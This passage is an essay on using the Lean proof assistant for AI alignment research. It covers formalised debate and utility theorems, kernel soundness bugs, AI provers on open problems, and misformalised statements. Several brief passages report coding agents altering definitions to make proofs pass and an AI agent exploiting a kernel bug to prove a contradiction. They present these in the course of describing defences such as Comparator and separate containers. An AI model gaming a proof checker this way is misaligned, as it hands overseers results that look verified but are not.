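By the theorem, if the correct answer is "yes", an honest Alice convinces the judge with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. If it is "no", an honest Bob wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Alice does. Irving explains that these numbers matter only because they exceed 1/2, since repetition can then make an error as unlikely as one wants. For example, a majority vote over 231 independent debates is right at least 99% of the time.

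The trusted definitions for such a theorem include the rules of the debate, the honest strategies, and the oracle that stands for human judgement. The probability of winning does not measure effort, so to justify the word "efficient", a formal statement also has to define what counts as a step and as a question to the oracle, and a reader has to check those definitions too. Irving called the first version of the theorem's statement "pretty lazy" and said he should probably fix it.

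### The utility theorem and its continuity axiom

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) presents a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, including the existence and uniqueness of a utility function. The trusted definitions are short and cover lotteries, mixtures of lotteries and the preference axioms.

The continuity axiom in Li's Lean code is wrong. It applies when an agent likes P at least as much as Q, likes Q at least as much as R, and prefers P to R. It then requires some mixture of P and R to be strictly better than Q, and another to be strictly worse, where both mixtures give P and R positive probability. This makes sense if Q lies strictly between P and R, but the code also allows Q to be P itself, in which case some mixture of P and R would have to be strictly better than P.

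1. Suppose the agent prefers a car to nothing. Let P and Q both be the car, and let R be nothing.
2. By continuity, some gamble between the car and nothing is strictly better than the car for certain.
3. By independence, mixing the car and nothing with the same third lottery preserves their order. Let the third lottery be the car. Mixing the car with itself gives the car, and mixing nothing with the car gives a gamble. The car for certain is therefore strictly better than every such gamble.
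4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the agent cannot prefer the car to nothing.

The same argument works for any two lotteries, so by completeness an agent that satisfies the axioms is indifferent between all lotteries. The theorem is true of such an agent, because a constant utility function represents its preferences, but it doesn't apply to any agent that strictly prefers one lottery to another. The fix is to require that the agent strictly prefer P to Q and Q to R, after which someone would have to run the proof again.

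The mistake would have been easy to catch by defining a single agent that prefers the car to nothing and trying to prove that it satisfies the axioms. The formalisation project on Manifund plans to put sanity checks next to its definitions.

Li presents AI alignment as an application of the theorem. A natural definition in these terms is that an AI system is aligned with a person if the two rank all lotteries the same way. Under the axioms as Li prints them, every system would be aligned with every person, because all of them would be indifferent between all lotteries. With the axiom repaired, the classical uniqueness result implies that the two rankings agree exactly when the utility functions differ only in their zero point and scale. The definition therefore adds nothing to the classical theorem, and it does not help determine a person's utility function or whether an AI system has the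 same one.

### Learning theory, and what is missing

ArtificialTheorems, which gasstationmanager describes in *Updates*, is a Lean library on the foundations of machine learning. It includes four groups of results:

- the convergence of stochastic gradient descent
- the universal approximation theorem, by which neural networks can approximate a wide class of functions
- the implicit regularisation of gradient descent, which is its tendency to favour some perfect fits over others
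- proper scoring rules, which reward a forecaster for reporting their true probabilities

Of these, implicit regularisation is the closest to the questions about what training selects. A convergence theorem typically shows that training settles on a solution, but not which one.

The developer, gasstationmanager, is not a learning theorist and worked with the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. The library keeps its theorem statements in a separate directory so that readers know what to inspect. Comparator and a similar tool, SafeVerify, check the proofs against those statements. gasstationmanager also runs VibeRegistry, which applies the same checks to other people's projects and lets experts sign off on the statements.

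Neither Foundation nor ArtificialTheorems lists reflective oracles, infra-Bayesian learning, the power-seeking theorems or Watanabe's theorems among its results. Brief searches found no machine-checked versions of logical induction or the theorems on corrigibility. The Manifund proposal names logical induction, Kosoy's work and quantilizers (an older MIRI design for agents that optimise only to a limited degree) as possible subjects.

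Some of these gaps would take much more work to fill than others. The central argument about power-seeking swaps rewards between finitely many states, and Thornley's theorems follow in a few steps from axioms about preferences. But Watanabe's theorems rely on the resolution of singularities, a deep result in algebraic geometry.

*Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2023), is another source of candidates. It groups results under headings such as unprovability, intractability and unfairness. Mario Brčić also maintains an AI Safety Formalization Atlas, but searches found no public copy.

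### What Lean's approval guarantees

If Lean's kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the proved statement follows from Lean's logical rules. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) examines what else must hold for the statement to be true, which depends on the statement's form.

Some theorems are Π₁ statements, which have the form "every whole number passes this test," where a program can carry out the test on any given number. One example is that DupocBot(k) defects against DefectBot for every k, since a program could run the whole search for any given k. A Π₁ statement proved in Lean is true as long as Lean's theory is consistent. If the statement were false, some number would fail the test, and the theory could prove this by carrying out the test, which would contradict the statement it had already proved.

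The theorem that two DupocBots cooperate for all k above some threshold has a different form, because no finite computation can confirm that a proposed threshold works for every larger k. A consistent theory could still prove that a threshold exists when there is none. To believe this theorem, a reader therefore has to believe that Lean's theory is *sound*, meaning that what it proves is true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean's theory cannot prove even its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so a reader who accepts a checked proof always has to take something on trust.

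### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. A Lean file can contain code that runs while Lean processes the file. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol found a bug that let such code make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that malicious code run this way already had more direct ways to do this. The bug did not affect Comparator, the recommended tool for checking a proof from somebody you don't trust.

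A second bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the claim that repeatedly applying a simple rule takes every positive whole number to 1. The disproof exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it three days later, and the developers pushed a fix within about an hour.

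According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), this bug could also get a false proof past Comparator. The independent checker nanoda did not have the bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both this bug and a separate one in nanoda, so even using two checkers is not a complete defence.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) records fixes for three more soundness issues found in adversarial testing with AI. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, OpenAI reported the issues, and one of its agents used one of them to produce two different proofs of a contradiction. The paper lists three ways to gain confidence in a kernel: rechecking each proof with an independent program, proving the kernel correct in another theory, or keeping the kernel small enough for people to check. To support independent checking, Lean lists a public benchmark of such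 programs, the Lean Kernel Arena, which opened in 2026.

An honest author is unlikely to trigger one of these bugs by accident, since the known exploits were built deliberately. The risk is greater when an AI agent writes the proofs, because training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards exploits. Duclaux and colleagues argue that it does not matter who wrote a proof once the kernel has checked it. This is right if the kernel is sound, and running their 159,000 lines through a second checker would make that assumption safer. A second checker would not have caught the mistake in Li's continuity axiom, because the axiom is part of the definitions, which every checker takes as given.

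## Whether the bottleneck is the proof or the statement

AI systems are getting better at finding proofs, but someone has to supply the statements to prove. How much automated provers can help with alignment therefore depends on how well they prove open statements and on how many alignment questions have been stated formally.

### What AI systems can now prove

*LeanMarathon* (2026) cites an early Google DeepMind result in which only 6.5% of 200 graded solutions that its AI had proposed to Paul Erdős's problems were "meaningfully correct". In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues tested AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for proofs in Lean. It resolved 9 of 353 statements taken from Erdős problems, and 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

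The nine Erdős statements came from seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. For another, the answer depends on what "density" means. The system refuted the statement under one reading and proved it under a second, and it is still open under a third. The success rate on the OEIS conjectures was more than three times as high, perhaps because, as *OEIS Open* (2026) suggests, most of them had received little attention.

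AI systems resolved famous open problems over the summer. In May, OpenAI announced that an AI system had disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Claude Fable 5 had found. On August 1, OpenAI published results on ten more problems and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

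Adamczewski and Bloom wanted to measure a success rate over a known number of problems. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Each of five models got one attempt, with a budget of $300, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

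With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra resolved five problems, at a total cost of over $220,000. One, from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers, none larger than N, in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ form such a set, and Erdős conjectured that N can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that N can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

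Repeated attempts helped only a little. Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts at two of the conjectures, while 172 attempts at 56 others all failed.

Results from October also show great but uneven ability. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) lists 110 solved research problems, and the published solutions to 55 of them credit an AI system with the key mathematics. In *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026), GPT-6 Astra spent two hours on each problem in a new benchmark and solved none. OpenAI's internal models proposed solutions to 21, and the benchmark's creators consider 10 of them genuine.

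*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantive use of AI. Of these, 103 were still open and 93 were partly resolved. The records were concentrated in a few fields of mathematics.

### A library of open statements

By November 2026, *Formal Conjectures* contained 7,559 statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open. More than half belong to number theory and combinatorics. Its sources include Erdős's problems, the OEIS, Wikipedia, and collections of problems in group theory and quantum information. None of its named sources is about AI alignment, although it also includes conjectures from recent papers.

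Alignment researchers could gain from such a library because it fixes the statement before anybody has a proof, so nobody can adjust the statement to suit the proof. When Alpöge announced the Jacobian counterexample, a formal proof against the library's existing statement confirmed it. The same happened with the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. OpenAI also used the library's statement when it proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time under an external force.

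Adding alignment problems would require new Lean definitions and lemmas for concepts such as policies, regret and credal sets. *Formal Conjectures* already needs 251 files of definitions and lemmas that mathlib lacks. Adamczewski and Bloom also warn that a model may find a correct argument and still fail because it has to recreate standard results missing from mathlib.

### How the MAIS repository came about

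Levine's Math for AI Safety (MAIS) repository grew out of a survey for mathematicians. For the survey, Claude Opus 4 read about 100 AI safety papers, summarised their results and techniques, and drafted each section. Levine chose the structure and edited the drafts extensively.

Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems overnight. GPT-5.6 Sol checked whether each problem was open, well posed and plausibly relevant to AI safety, and those that passed became the start of the repository's main list. In a post announcing the repository, Levine described more than 100 pages of problems in eight research agendas and invited corrections.

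A model can often show that a problem is badly posed by pointing to an undefined term or a trivial answer. Relevance is harder to check because it depends on whether an answer would change what anyone does about AI, which no calculation can establish.

Levine reports that the AI Safety Formalization Atlas includes verdicts on submitted solutions. Searches found no public count of submissions or verdicts. At least one result, Memana's counterexample to the conjecture about a single neuron, has appeared as a paper.

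### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A *misformalisation* is a formal statement that does not capture the intended one. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 of them. The project sorts them by where the mistake arose:

- In a *translation* error, the informal statement is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version departs from it.
- In an *underspecified* problem, the informal statement leaves out a detail that Lean needs, such as an obvious exclusion of trivial cases.
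- In a *source* error, the informal statement is not what its author intended.

Formalising a problem can improve its original statement, as happened with Erdős Problem 978. The problem was whether, for a polynomial f of degree k, infinitely many values f(n) are divisible by no (k − 2)th power other than 1. After several attempts to write this in Lean, contributors realised that it needed more conditions. One condition excludes polynomials for which the (k − 2)th power of some prime divides every value, because the answer for those is trivially no.

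Misformalisations are common enough that *OpenFrontiers* treats one as more likely than a real solution whenever Lean accepts a proof of one of its open problems, so people review the statement before anyone claims a discovery. The paper on the prover *h1* (2026) reports eight proofs of targets from *Formal Conjectures*, two of which came only after the statements were corrected.

These problems at least started with a fairly clear meaning. In August 2026, an online overview of alignment research tried to reduce each of the field's open problems to a proposition that is either true or false. Its author wrote the accompanying Lean code with Claude Fable. For debate, the code defined a claim as a formula built from basic facts with "and", "or" and "not". One theorem showed that if the judge is right about every basic fact, optimal play leads to the right verdict.

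A reader objected that such a judge could evaluate the whole formula in linear time, without any debaters. The definitions had left out the reason for debate, which is that the judge cannot check everything. Another theorem showed that a mistake by the judge can certify a false claim, but it covered only one example, in which a mistaken judge reached a wrong verdict. A third theorem had "debate" in its name but was about inequalities between integers.

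The author accepted most of these criticisms and later revised the overview. The field's open problems appeared in the code as axioms, which the author described as hypotheses to check. Lean correctly accepted all of this code. It accepts axioms without proof, so a theorem that depends on one establishes only what would follow if the axiom were true.

### Keeping a statement faithful

Because coding agents sometimes alter definitions to ease a proof, people who run provers compare the result with a trusted copy of the statement. Comparator, the tool that Adamczewski and Bloom used, takes a trusted file with the statement and an untrusted file with the proof, and compiles each in a sandbox. It accepts the proof only under these conditions:

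1. The two files state the same theorem.
2. Every definition that the theorem depends on is identical in both.
3. The proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. This also excludes the placeholder `sorry`.
4. The kernel accepts the whole proof when Comparator runs it again from scratch.

Adamczewski and Bloom ran the model and Comparator in separate containers, so a model that tampered with its own copy of mathlib gained nothing.

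Comparator offers no protection if a model also wrote the trusted file. One remedy is for people to write the definitions and statements and leave only the proofs to AI. This is practical when the statement is much shorter than the proof, as in Duclaux and colleagues' work, where ten definitions precede 159,000 lines of proof. *Formal Conjectures* is no longer written only by people. Most of its recent submissions use AI tools, but a person who knows both Lean and the subject still has to review each one.

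One way to test a definition is to prove sanity-check lemmas, which are statements that should obviously follow from it. Over a third of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are tests or basic facts of this kind. For debate, a useful lemma would be that some claims take too long for the judge to settle alone. Anyone who tried to prove this from the August definitions would have discovered the problem.

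Provers can help with this work too. *Formal Conjectures* regularly runs AlphaProof to try to prove and disprove its statements. When people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalisations, so an unexpectedly easy proof is a reason to reread the definitions.

### A question of Kosoy's that AI agents answered

As recently as March 2026, a contributor to *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* wrote that AI was good for simple empirical tests but was otherwise mostly a better search engine. In November, AI agents answered an open question from Kosoy's work on prediction.

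Kosoy is looking for algorithms that run quickly and provably make few mistakes when predicting patterned sequences. She describes patterns in two ways.

- A *zipline program* builds a string by interleaving shorter strings, and can use the same piece many times. Interleaving abc, AB and 1234 gives aA1bB2c, which ends there because AB has run out.
- An *arithmetic repetition system* lists some letters outright and copies the rest. Each copying rule takes letters from one evenly spaced set of positions to another, later one.

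For a string of length n, let Z be the size of the smallest zipline program and A the size of the smallest repetition system. Kosoy proved that A is at most a constant times n^(1/3) · Z, and asked whether the factor n^(1/3) was tight. She already had a polynomial-time predictor that makes at most about A log n mistakes. If the true factor had been a power of log n, this predictor would have made few mistakes on every string with a small Z, which no known polynomial-time predictor does.

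*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) showed that the best exponent is 1/4. A is at most 2n^(1/4) · Z for every string of length n, and at every large enough length some string of 0s and 1s comes close to this bound. For a string of a trillion letters, n^(1/4) is 1,000, while n^(1/3) is 10,000.

1. When a zipline program uses a piece many times, it writes the piece along many evenly spaced sets of positions. A repetition system can copy most of these letters from an earlier use.
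2. It cannot do so for letters that no earlier use has written. These letters form stretches, and different uses take turns at coming first. Paying for every stretch separately, however short, gives a bound of the same order as Kosoy's.
3. The short stretches crowd together near the beginning of each piece. Handling those letters one at a time is cheaper, and this lowers the exponent to 1/4.
4. To show that no smaller exponent works, Mayer's paper constructs a string in which many uses take turns at coming first, and fills those stretches with random bits. With high probability, no copying rule can reproduce many of the bits at once.

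Kosoy's predictor therefore gets no good guarantee in terms of Z by this route. Whether some other polynomial-time predictor has one is still open.

Agents running Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code, which covers nearly everything in the paper. Mayer chose the question and the research directions, selected the results, and checked the main definitions and statements in Lean. The question needed little preparation because Kosoy had already defined both kinds of description. Mayer only had to decide what "tight" should mean, and interpreted it as the smallest exponent that works for all strings.

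### Whether definitions are the hard part

The optimistic view is that theoretical alignment research now has a second chance. For years it had few people and many unproved conjectures, but an attempt at a proof now costs hundreds or thousands of dollars instead of months of a specialist's time. On this view, researchers can help most by stating their questions precisely enough for a prover to attempt.

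Others answer that the field has few questions in that form. Altair (2025) writes in *Agent foundations* that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects they should study. Even the mathematician who proposed formalising AI safety research in Lean concedes that a lack of good definitions and conjectures holds the field back more than a lack of proofs. Some researchers go further and consider alignment more a conceptual problem than a mathematical one, so they think a list of exact problems would direct newcomers away from what matters.

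The difficulty also arises outside alignment. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

Mayer's result supports the optimists, at least for learning theory, because AI agents answered a question that had already been stated exactly. Levine's own list is more mixed. MAIS-06, on modular addition, is fully specified, but MAIS-01, on Löb's theorem, still needs a proof system, and MAIS-07, on learning in stages, needs a definition. Critch addressed his 2016 list, *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1*, to people "with a taste for theory-building", and its first problem is also to find a definition.

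The sceptics therefore seem right about the central questions of agent foundations, such as what a counterfactual is or what it means for a program to contain a world model. The debate code from August shows the risk of formalising such questions too early, since the resulting theorems can be true without helping to answer the original question.

Still, making proofs easier to produce can speed up the search for definitions. Short arguments showed that Levine's candidate definition for MAIS-07 fails in two-layer networks and that Kosoy's conjecture about utility functions was false as first stated. A prover could find many such failures within hours of somebody proposing a definition, though people would have to propose the next one.

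A definition that survives these tests may still be the wrong one. Altair takes the theory of computation as a model, because Alan Turing found a definition there that people could build on before general-purpose computers existed. A critic of the essay replied that computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition, and that many other intuitive ideas still lack one.

People were persuaded that Turing had the right definition of computability partly by theorems showing that Turing machines, Alonzo Church's lambda calculus and the general recursive functions, which look quite different, all define exactly the same class of functions. If researchers had several independent definitions of an agent, a prover could look for similar equivalences between them.
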